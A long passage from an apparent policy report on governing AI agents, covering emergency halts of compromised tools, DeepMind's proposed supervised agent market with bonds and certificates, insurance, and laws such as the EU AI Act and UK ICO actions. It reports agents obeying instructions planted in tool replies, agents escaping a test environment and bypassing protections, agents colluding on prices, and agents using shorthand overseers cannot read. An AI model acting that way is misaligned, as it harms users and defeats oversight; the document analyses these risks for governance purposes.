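A halt across operators would first need a trigger. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 widely used tools, and attackers compromise one of them every ten days on average. The monitor detects 95% of these attacks and wrongly flags one in a thousand uncompromised tools each day. It would raise about ten false alarms a day and roughly one true alarm every ten days, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

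Requiring a second monitor to agree would help a great deal if the two made independent mistakes. With the same error rates, about 90% of their joint alarms would be real. But if the second monitor repeated 5% of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both ran on the same model, only about 15% of joint alarms would be real.

Whether 15% is enough depends on the cost of stopping. A halt is worthwhile when p > C/H, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, C is the cost of the interruption and H is the harm the halt would prevent. If a one-hour halt costs each of the 40 organisations $5,000, C is $200,000. If an attack would do $2 million of damage in that hour, the halt is justified at any probability above 10%, so a joint alarm would be enough. If some of the organisations use the tool to schedule hospital care and the interruption would cost $1 million, the probability has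 to exceed 50%.

These numbers are invented, but they support a short automatic pause for most tools, then a human decision. Services that could harm someone by stopping should be able to register in advance. They could then get a warning and a chance to switch to a backup before the tool goes offline.

Agents also need to know why a tool has stopped. An agent that receives no answer may search a public directory for a replacement, as the monitor-buying agent did, and the attacker could have one waiting there. Calls to the halted tool should therefore return a signed message that tells the agent's software to wait or to ask a person.

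### A body with the standing to give orders

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, proposes answers for the most powerful systems. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The trigger would be a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

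According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November.

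A volunteer-run tool server and most registries would fall far below these thresholds. The government could still send an order to a large model provider whose agents were obeying the planted instructions, if their behaviour counted as a loss of control. But shutting down a model used by millions of people because of one compromised translation server would be disproportionate, and agents running on other models would keep obeying the instructions. This case calls for a much narrower order, requiring everyone to stop using one named tool.

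Registries, hosting companies, model providers and large deployers could give a coordinator that power by contract, much as banks accept the rules of a card network. An existing CERT might be a good choice, because it already receives reports and has no tools of its own to promote. The coordinator could pause a named tool for an hour, and extend the pause to a day if its staff confirmed the attack. A longer pause should require a regulator or a court. Tomašev and colleagues caution that central oversight of large agent populations may not be possible, but this coordinator would rely on members willing to report attacks and act on its orders, so it would not need to watch everyone.

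If the publisher and its hosting company refused to sign, members could still block the server for their own agents, but only a government could make the host disconnect it for everyone.

### Forged orders and political ones

The power to halt a popular tool would attract attackers, since a single forged order could interrupt thousands of businesses. Members should therefore act only on orders with valid digital signatures. Requiring several people to sign makes forgery harder but slows the response. Suppose five people hold keys, and each can be reached within ten minutes 80% of the time, independently of the others. At least three will be available 94% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time. Requiring any three signatures would protect against one or two stolen keys and still usually work at night.

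An attacker might also provoke a genuine halt order. One person could pose as fifty deployers and report a competitor's tool, so the coordinator should count reports by verified principal and inspect the tool's replies itself. An attacker who actually compromises a competitor's tool to have it halted is harder to deal with. The halt would then be correct, and the publisher's best protection would be a quick restart.

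Governments could misuse the system too. Several have shut off internet access during protests or elections, and they might be tempted to use halt orders against translation or news tools. Every order should expire automatically and identify the tool and the evidence against it. The coordinator could keep the evidence secret for a day to avoid helping the attacker, then publish it so that the tool's owner could challenge the order. These rules would not restrain a government that controlled both the coordinator and the courts, so members in other countries should be free to reject an order that arrives without evidence.

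### Who pays for a mistaken halt

A publisher that turns off its own server usually needs little legal protection. A registry that blocks someone else's tool may need more, and a hosting company that disconnects a paying customer may be breaking a contract. If either could face a large claim for acting on a false alarm, its lawyers might advise it to wait.

American courts generally protect stock exchanges from damages claims over decisions they make as regulators. Lawmakers could give similar protection to anyone who follows a valid halt order, and to a coordinator that had reasonable evidence when it issued one. The protection should end once they learn the alarm was false, so that it gives nobody a reason to leave an uncompromised tool offline.

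This would leave honest publishers and their users to bear the cost of mistakes, as stock traders do when a halt interrupts their business. A fund to cover these losses would be fairer, because one publisher may lose most of its income while everyone else gains security. If the coordinator made six mistakes a year and each cost $200,000, a fund with 2,000 paying members would need $600 a year from each. Small publishers could join free. Members would also have a reason to complain if false alarms became common.

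### Starting again

A compromised tool needs repairs before it can restart, unlike an exchange, which can reopen at a fixed time because nothing is broken. The publisher has to regain control of the server, replace its keys and show an outside reviewer that its replies are free of planted instructions. Deployers have to search their agents' memories and summaries for those instructions, because an agent that restarts with them may resume following them. They also need to change any passwords their agents could have sent to the attacker.

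OpenAI's pause in September gives some idea of how long this can take. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days while it investigated, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it added blocks at two independent layers of its network. According to TechSpot, it also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. OpenAI could make all these decisions itself. With 40 organisations, some would be ready within hours and others might need weeks, so the coordinator should let them reconnect separately. Those whose agents handle no sensitive data could go first, since a new problem among them would do less damage.

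### Joint halts and competition law

The coordinator's members would often be competitors, and an agreement among competitors to refuse a tool can look like a boycott. If several companies that sell translation tools sat on the committee that halted a free competitor, the free tool's publisher would have reason to be suspicious.

Coordination in the name of safety can bring a legal challenge, which gives AI companies some reason for caution. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and others faced an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. TechSpot links the suit to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public support for a call by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to slow down so that safeguards could catch up. The suit doesn't show that anyone broke the law, and a dispute about the pace of AI development is a poor guide to how a court would treat a one-hour halt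 of a compromised server.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for limited protection. It shielded companies from many antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats. Congress wrote it mainly for exchanging warnings, so it would be risky to assume such a law also covers an order to stop someone else's tool. A new law could explicitly cover short halts, provided that the coordinator's own staff decide under published criteria. Members would supply technical evidence about the attack, but they would have no vote on whether to halt a competitor's tool and no reason to discuss prices or product plans.

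## Google DeepMind's supervised agent market: who sets the terms of entry

An emergency coordinator has power only over companies that have agreed to obey it, and only during an emergency. In their paper on layered defences, Tomašev and colleagues propose supervising agents all the time by having them trade inside a partly closed market. To enter, an agent would have to pass tests and identify its owner. Once inside, it would pay for any costs it imposed on others, and its owner would lose a deposit if the agent misbehaved.

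The proposal also addresses risks beyond bad purchases. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single model. In their example, one agent divides the work on a financial report among three others, which search the news, extract figures from company filings and analyse the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. A large enough network might combine skills like this across most kinds of work, and could be dangerous even if every agent in it had passed its own safety tests. The proposed market is designed for that future network, and many parts of the design still need development.

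### How an agent would trade inside

An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies agent markets by whether somebody designed them and by how easily activity passes in and out. Today's open ecosystem grew without a designer and has almost no boundary, whereas the DeepMind market would be designed and would control what crosses its boundary.

If the monitor purchase took place in this market, the buyer's agent and the comparison tool would each have a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner. The tool's registered role would determine which data it could reach, so it could not open order histories. Information from the internet would arrive only through approved connections, and a person would check the order before it took effect outside the market.

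These gates create what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so can also let harm out. Human checks are a weak remedy at large scale. If agents made ten million purchases a day and each check took one minute, the market would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. A capable group of agents might also learn to manipulate the reviewers.

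The proposal has four layers, and each combines work that software can do with work that needs an institution.

| Layer | Main contents | What software can do | What an institution has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Gates, identities, fees, bonds, circuit breakers | Collect fees, hold bonds, record trades | Verify owners, set fees, decide who loses a bond |
| Baseline agent safety | Entry tests, off switches, protection against planted instructions | Run the tests | Choose the pass mark, issue and withdraw certificates |
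| Monitoring and oversight | Risk indicators, practice attacks, investigations | Flag unusual patterns | Employ trained overseers with authority to intervene |
| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Calculate premiums | License insurers and auditors, enforce judgments, make agreements with other countries |

Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to provide oversight. The four layers protect the market only if they don't fail together, and a single operator in charge of them all could weaken them all at once.

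### How large a bond has to be

Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond with a neutral holder. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, software would automatically send the money to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for the size of the bond.

Suppose an owner can gain $200 by having an agent cheat on a task, and the market punishes one cheat in ten by taking the owner's bond. With a bond of S dollars, cheating costs the owner 0.1 × S on average, so the bond deters cheating only if S exceeds $2,000. In general, S must exceed g/p, where g is the gain and p is the chance of punishment. If the market also took back the $200 from every cheat it caught, a bond of just over $1,800 would be enough. Better detection would lower the required bond much more. If the overseer caught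 half of all cheats, a bond of just over $400 would be enough, even without taking back the gain.

The overseer will sometimes punish honest agents too. If it wrongly takes the bond on 1% of honest tasks, cheating raises the risk of losing the bond from 1% to 10%, so the bond has to exceed $200/0.09, or about $2,222. An honest agent would then lose about $22 per task on average to false findings, and one that earned $15 per task would leave the market. The holder should therefore hold a disputed bond until someone has heard an appeal. "Negligent" is also a legal judgment, and the overseer can't make it until somebody has written down how careful an agent's owner must be.

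One bond may have to cover many tasks. An agent that takes on twenty at once could cheat on all of them before the overseer reviewed any, for a gain of $4,000. The overseer would have an 88% chance of catching at least one cheat, but with a $2,000 bond the owner would lose only about $1,757 on average. Deterring this owner would take a bond of about $4,554.

A cheat who returns under a new name has to post another bond, so cheap new identities don't directly defeat the bond. But they do prevent the market from safely accepting a smaller bond from established agents. If expulsion would cost an owner $1,500 in future profits, that threat deters some cheating by itself, and the bond needs to exceed only $500. If the owner can come back the next day under a name that costs $10, the bond has to rise to $1,990. New names can also make cheating harder to detect. If an owner spreads the cheating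 across many names, an overseer that looks for repeated complaints about one agent might catch only 2% of it, and the necessary bond would then be $10,000. Linking every agent to a verified owner prevents much of this, though one person can still set up several companies.

Bonds can cost honest small developers more than they cost large companies. An agent that handles fifty tasks at a time, each with its own $2,000 bond, ties up $100,000. A large company that borrows at 5% would pay $5,000 a year for that money, while a small developer that borrows at 20% would pay $20,000, if it could get a loan at all. At 10,000 tasks a year, that adds 50 cents per task for the large company and $2 for the small developer.

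A large bond is also poor evidence of a safe agent. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) points out that a rich owner can stake a lot on a badly prepared agent, while an owner with little money may be able to stake only a little on a very well prepared one. A surety company could post the bond for a fee, as often happens in construction. It would have to recover any forfeited money from the developer, who would otherwise have nothing to lose. Because the company would also inspect agents before backing them, it would decide which small developers could enter.

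### Fees for costs that fall on others

A market can also impose a Pigouvian tax, which charges agents for the costs they impose on other participants. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. Software would compare each submission with verified entries and charge a high fee if the submission was, say, 95% redundant and a low one if it was new and verifiable.

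If a database of product reviews handles 100,000 searches a month, and one duplicate review adds 0.002 cents to the cost of each search, the duplicate costs other users $2 a month. A seller's agent that gains 50 cents by posting the duplicate will post it if posting is free, but not if the fee is $2.

A report's similarity to earlier ones is an unreliable sign that it is redundant. If ten buyers independently report that a monitor overheats, the tenth report may closely resemble the first but still be useful as confirmation. An invented fault would look new, so somebody has to verify submissions, and whoever does so gains some control over the product information that agents rely on. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes desirable and that each kind of database would need its own way of estimating value.

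They also suggest very small charges on interactions between agents, modelled on taxes on financial trades. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that asked fifty shops for a price would pay five cents, while one that sent a million requests overnight would pay $1,000. An operator that kept the revenue would have a reason to set the charge too high, so it should go to a fund the operator does not control.

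### When careful agents cost more

Safety checks use computing power and time, which can drive careful agents out of a market if buyers can't tell them from careless ones. Suppose a careful agent costs $1.25 per task to run and its work is worth $1.50 to a buyer, while a careless agent costs $1.00 and its work is worth $1.05. If 40% of agents are careful, the average task is worth 0.4 × $1.50 + 0.6 × $1.05, or $1.23. Buyers won't pay more than that, so the owners of careful agents can't cover their costs and withdraw them, leaving only careless ones. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example.

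Tomašev and colleagues propose a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more. In this example, the owners of careful agents would stay in the market if the certificate cost less than 25 cents per task. But the certificate wouldn't protect outsiders, because a buyer gains nothing by paying extra to keep an agent from overloading a stranger's website. The market therefore also needs minimum tests for every agent.

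Those tests cannot establish that an agent is safe. Reid and colleagues explain that one example can show a dangerous ability, but no number of tests can rule one out if the agent's owner wants to hide it. Results also go out of date. A booking agent might pass its test in a marketplace with a few rivals and be competing with dozens for the same slots six months later.

Private certification has already begun. The start-up AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and it runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The British standards body BSI audits the applicant's policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, compared the arrangement to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags.

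A certifier that wants to sell insurance has a reason to pass its customers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave inflated ratings to investments whose issuers paid them. AIUC can reply that it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC carries the risk itself rather than passing it to another insurer. Tomašev and colleagues mention a system of licensed private auditors and insurers that compete to certify agents. Developers might then choose the most lenient certifier, so a government would have to inspect the auditors and withdraw some licences.

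### What insurers cover and exclude

In the DeepMind proposal, insurance would compensate victims and help control entry, because insurers would refuse to cover agents that lack adequate safeguards. Insurers are still deciding whether to cover agents at all.

An ordinary American business liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They define generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model appears to fit that definition.

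The three exclusions differ in scope. ISO's parent company, Verisk, summarised them for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CG 40 47 is the broadest and removes cover for all three kinds of harm. CG 40 48 removes it only for wrongs in the defamation category, and CG 35 08 only for injury and damage under a company's cover for its products and finished work. An agent that defamed a volunteer programmer could therefore leave its operator uninsured under CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, but not under CG 35 08. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to any use or development of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

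The wording does not show how many businesses have lost cover. Insurance Journal reported in July that Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, had seen more insurers file to use them but thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead.

Cyber insurers have been more willing to cover agents. Most were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security breach, and an agent can do damage with access its owner gave it. For instance, a company might let an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose customers' data, with no hacker involved and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

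Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI that performs badly or gives false answers. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor raised $10 million in October for a plan to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Older policies covered cyber risk without mentioning it, until insurers excluded it and sold separate cover. The law firm Fenwick thinks AI may follow the same path. If it does, insurance for agents will probably become common, but insurers have few past claims on which to base prices.

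Losses that strike many customers at once are harder to insure than ordinary mistakes. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an agent, should expect to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the customers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that hits everyone, the expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer owes $100 million in a year when the flaw occurs. Claims Journal found that some in the industry were already discussing exclusions for this kind of event.

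That is a problem for the DeepMind proposal, which needs insurance most for harm that many agents cause together. Governments may have to cover the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism.

### The choice to stay outside

An honest seller might accept the market's tests and bond to win customers' trust, but the operator of the malicious comparison tool would gain nothing by joining. The market could forbid its members to deal with outsiders, but then the agent buying a monitor could not buy from an ordinary shop.

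As the market grew, it would become harder to avoid, and its operator would gain power at the same rate. A seller that makes $100,000 a year in profit, a tenth of it through the market, would lose $10,000 if expelled, and would leave if the safety rules cost more than that. If nine-tenths of its profit came through the market, it would lose $90,000, so it would accept almost any safety rule, but also a $50,000 entry fee that had nothing to do with safety.

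Some of the proposed safeguards would increase this power. Agents may learn to stay just below a published limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to keep their exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do. A suspended seller could not tell whether the operator had applied the same trigger to the operator's own agents. An outside auditor could check this and publish how often the market suspended each company's agents. The operator would also hold a record of every trade and every owner's legal identity, which competitors and governments would want to see.

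### Capture by companies, states and agents

Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captured this infrastructure could disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. A company may be able to capture it by buying it. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and Ruan objects that the site now answers to a business whose interests may differ from those of the people it serves. A government could order the operator of the market's directory to expel agents that worked for journalists or opposition parties, and every other safeguard would keep running normally.

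Agents might gain control without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which agents with good reputations attract more business, collect more ratings and keep their advantage regardless of quality. Money could have a similar effect, because Reid and colleagues also cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, and an agent could spend its profits on computing power that made it more capable still. Tomašev and colleagues would limit or tax such accumulation, but a limit on each owner would miss a group of agents that had different owners and acted together.

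### Watching agents that no platform sees whole

Inside the market, overseers could map which agents deal with one another and look for a group that is becoming tightly connected, gathering resources and suddenly solving problems that none of its members could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues treat that combination as a possible sign of AGI.

Nobody has such a map of the open internet. If three platforms each hosted a third of all agents, and agents dealt with one another at random, two-thirds of their dealings would be between agents on different platforms, and each platform would see only its own agent's side. If one agent from each platform agreed with one another never to pay more than $220 for a monitor, each platform would see only a single agent bargaining hard.

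Platforms could combine their figures without revealing them to one another. Suppose three platforms had seen 40, 25 and 35 agents refuse to pay more than $220. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. The three altered counts look meaningless separately but still add up to 100. Reid and colleagues say methods for combining information across deployments are at an early stage. The method described here works only if the platforms count the same thing honestly, and it leaves out agents that run on private laptops.

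Partial monitoring could still cover a lot of consumer shopping. Meta, OpenAI and a few firms that filter web traffic could produce useful totals now. They should send these totals to an independent body that needs a court's permission to ask for names, because the underlying records show what people buy and why.

Overseers also have to understand what agents tell one another. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may develop an efficient shorthand that people can't read. A market's rules could require a plain-language version of every message, but that version might be inaccurate.

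### Voluntary standards without a single operator

Under polycentric governance, deployers would choose among several registries, certifiers and reputation services, so no single operator would have all this power. If one registry rejected a developer, the developer could try another, and members could leave a registry that a company or government had captured.

MIT's Project NANDA is assembling an early version of a registry in which many institutions record agents' accuracy, punctuality and past incidents. Reid and colleagues caution that the agents supply these reports about one another, and that no operator is responsible for the resulting scores. Language models that summarise such reports also tend to give praise more weight than criticism, so a fair system would have to reward people for reporting bad experiences.

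Freedom to choose a registry also helps cheats, who can move to the one that checks applicants least. Registries could reduce this problem by honouring each other's bans for proven serious misconduct, but not refusals to admit newcomers. Proven cheats would then have few places to go, while a small developer who couldn't meet one registry's conditions could still try others. Several markets with common minimum rules would miss more misconduct than one large market, but they are probably safer, because a captured operator of a single market could do harm that nobody else could correct.

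### Who appoints the first rule-makers

Somebody still has to write the common rules, and Ruan's answer to who should do it begins with a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Dividing each of these functions into the same four parts produces sixteen institutions, including a treasury, a legislature and a court of appeal.

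Ruan asked four yes-or-no questions about each of 16 institutions in the OpenClaw ecosystem and, as of March 2026, answered yes to 12 of the 64, or 19%. Nine institutions had some technical infrastructure and three had working procedures, but none had formal links to the others or a basis in written principles. The percentage means little outside Parsons' theory, which Ruan treats as a checklist rather than a proven law, and it was calculated before ClawHub introduced its broader scanning system. The pattern of infrastructure developing ahead of formal rules is more convincing, because developers can sell wallets and payment tools but can't profit from a court of appeal.

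Ruan would set up a constitution and membership rules first, then monitoring and certification, and then an appeals system. But Ruan warns that enforcing membership rules without appeals could shut people out with no remedy. The appeals body should therefore open as soon as anyone can be expelled.

Ruan estimates that the first institutions would cost $1 million to $5 million a year. A fee on skills and x402 payments could cover part of this. If x402 handled 150 million payments a year, roughly its reported total to date, a one-cent fee on each would raise $1.5 million, but many of the payments are worth less than a cent. Ruan also expects help from public bodies that already pay for AI safety work.

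Under this plan, the OpenClaw Foundation would convene the people who draft the constitution, but nobody elected the foundation to choose them. Ruan considers public consultation, rules that expire and supervision by outside standards bodies, but concedes that none "fully dissolves the circularity." The US government's backing helped ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, through this stage in 1998. Agent ecosystems have no equivalent sponsor, and many countries would object if one government took that role.

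An election would not solve the problem, because someone must first decide who can vote. One vote per agent would favour whoever ran the most agents, and votes in proportion to money would favour the rich. Quadratic voting tries to limit the influence of money by charging n² credits for n votes, so 100 credits buy one person only ten votes. But the same person could buy 100 votes by spreading the credits over 100 false identities. Ruan notes that Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme that used this method, suffered such attacks. One vote per verified person would be harder to manipulate. The electorate should include people who run no agents, such as a shopkeeper whose website other people's agents can overload.

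The first rule-makers may have to appoint themselves, as the founders of many institutions have, but they can limit how long their decisions last. A founding committee could hold an election within a year, as the Agent Name Service's founding committee must. It could also reserve seats for small developers and consumers, and let its rules lapse unless its elected successor renewed them. Members should be free to leave a market with their bonds and records of good conduct. Those records are useful only if other markets accept them, so the common rules should require every market to do so.

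## Laws and bills on AI agents: what governments can compel

A deployer can avoid a private market's rules by staying out of that market, but it cannot avoid the law that way. Governments have used their power to compel mainly on the companies that train the largest models. Few laws written for AI apply to a company that only deploys an agent, a marketplace such as ClawHub, or a hobbyist who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Older laws on privacy, fraud and hacking can apply to all of them.

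| Measure | Binding | When it applies | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly since August 2, 2026; high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 | Covered in a voluntary code for developers of the most powerful models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since January 2026 | No specific rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | From January 1, 2027 | No specific rule |
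| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | No specific rule |
| Singapore's agent framework | No | Published in January 2026, revised in May | Describes the risks and gives advice |
| UK data protection law | Yes | Already in force | Relevant when agents exchange personal data |

### Agents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent normally contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for both models and AI systems apply.

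The Act's strictest duties for models apply to developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, including risks from a model's autonomy and its use in agents. The Commission can also consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether a model below that threshold poses systemic risk.

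A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) welcomed it as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting. But a developer can address those risks only partly, because it can test a hundred copies of its own model together but can't test them with agents that other companies have yet to release.

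The EU AI Act's rules for deployers depend on what the agent does. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so the company using it will have to keep its logs and assign someone to oversee it. These duties don't cover an agent that buys monitors, because it isn't high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which are still unfinished.

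The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office power over certain systems that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office could therefore oversee an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority would normally oversee another company's agent built on the same model.

Since August 2, 2026, anyone who builds an agent that deals with people must make sure those people know it is an AI. The European Commission (2026) described its guidelines on this duty as covering agents that interact with people. Nair, writing for the news site Forkast, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the Commission's three documents explaining the duty overlook autonomous agents. The criticism fits better when two agents negotiate and no person is present to be told.

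The Act's ban on harmful manipulation has a similar gap. It covers AI that distorts a person's behaviour, so it might not apply if a seller's agent tricked a buyer's agent, even though the buyer would lose money. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and it has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than any of these developers earns in an average day. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up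 to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so.

These laws target catastrophes, so they are poorly suited to most of the harm that agents do. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If agents lost over $1 billion across millions of unrelated purchases, the losses would not meet this definition.

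Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have been a reportable incident in California. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company.

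### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary and written mainly for companies that deploy them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

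The May revision of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, added a section on interacting agents. In one example, a customer-service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent at the same company blocks large refunds. In another, pricing agents at different companies watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. IMDA warns that such outcomes are harder to test for when agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation may be unable to see inside the others' systems.

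IMDA advises companies to give every agent a unique identity, tie it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keep a central list of agents. It also says that an agent should not have more authority than the person it acts for, and that contracts with outside suppliers should make clear who is responsible for matters such as security and data protection.

The framework also describes how a software company, Dayos, decided what its IT agent could do. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This method works well for a company that controls the whole system.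 It would be harder to apply to the monitor purchase, where the company cannot tell how likely an unknown tool is to give false ratings.

For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and keeping the software off devices that hold sensitive data. This is good advice for hobbyists, but the framework has no penalty for ignoring it.

### Britain's privacy regulator and the reach of existing law

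The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, announced on October 8, 2026 that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO was concerned about agents that had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. The ICO has not announced any finding that the four organisations broke the law. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

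On the same day, the ICO opened a 37-page call for evidence on agents, which closed on November 20. The call creates no new duties, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence in the call. One concerns logs that record an agent's identity next to each action and reveal any later tampering. Another concerns what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. When an agent connects to a tool that nobody at the company has heard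 of, it may be unclear whether the tool's operator is a controller or a processor.

The ICO's approach reflects a widely held view that existing law covers most of the harm agents can do. In March 2026, it agreed with the British regulators for competition, financial services and communications that current rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents. Its November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), set out how existing law applies to agents in online advertising. California's attorney general has taken a similar approach against OpenAI, citing two laws that are much older than AI agents.

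Existing data protection law can cover leaked customer records, competition law covers price-fixing, and fraud law covers a tool that deliberately gives false ratings. But these laws mostly apply after someone has identified the party responsible. They generally don't require a deployer to make its agent traceable by strangers, or let a regulator order forty companies to stop using one tool.

Existing law can also be hard to comply with. The ICO spent two years scrutinising large AI developers, and ten of them have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. But Stan reports that the ICO believes current training practices still make it difficult for developers to comply. The ICO also concedes in its call for evidence that policy alone cannot solve many of the problems with agents.

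### What each rule requires of four actors

| Actor | EU AI Act | The three state laws | Singapore's framework | UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model developer | Documentation; risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models | A published safety framework and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Some voluntary advice | A lawful basis for using personal data in training |
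| Company deploying an agent | Oversight and logs for high-risk uses; disclosure to people if it built the agent | Nothing | Voluntary advice on permissions, identity and oversight | Security, transparency and a lawful basis whenever the agent handles personal data |
| Marketplace operator | Usually nothing, unless it also supplies AI systems | Nothing | Little direct advice | Duties for its own users' data |
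| Hobbyist with an open-weight model | Almost nothing for personal use | Nothing | Voluntary advice | Nothing for purely household use |

In 2003, the EU's highest court held that the household exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. British data protection law grew out of the same EU rules, so a hobbyist whose agent published an attack on a named programmer probably could not rely on the exemption.

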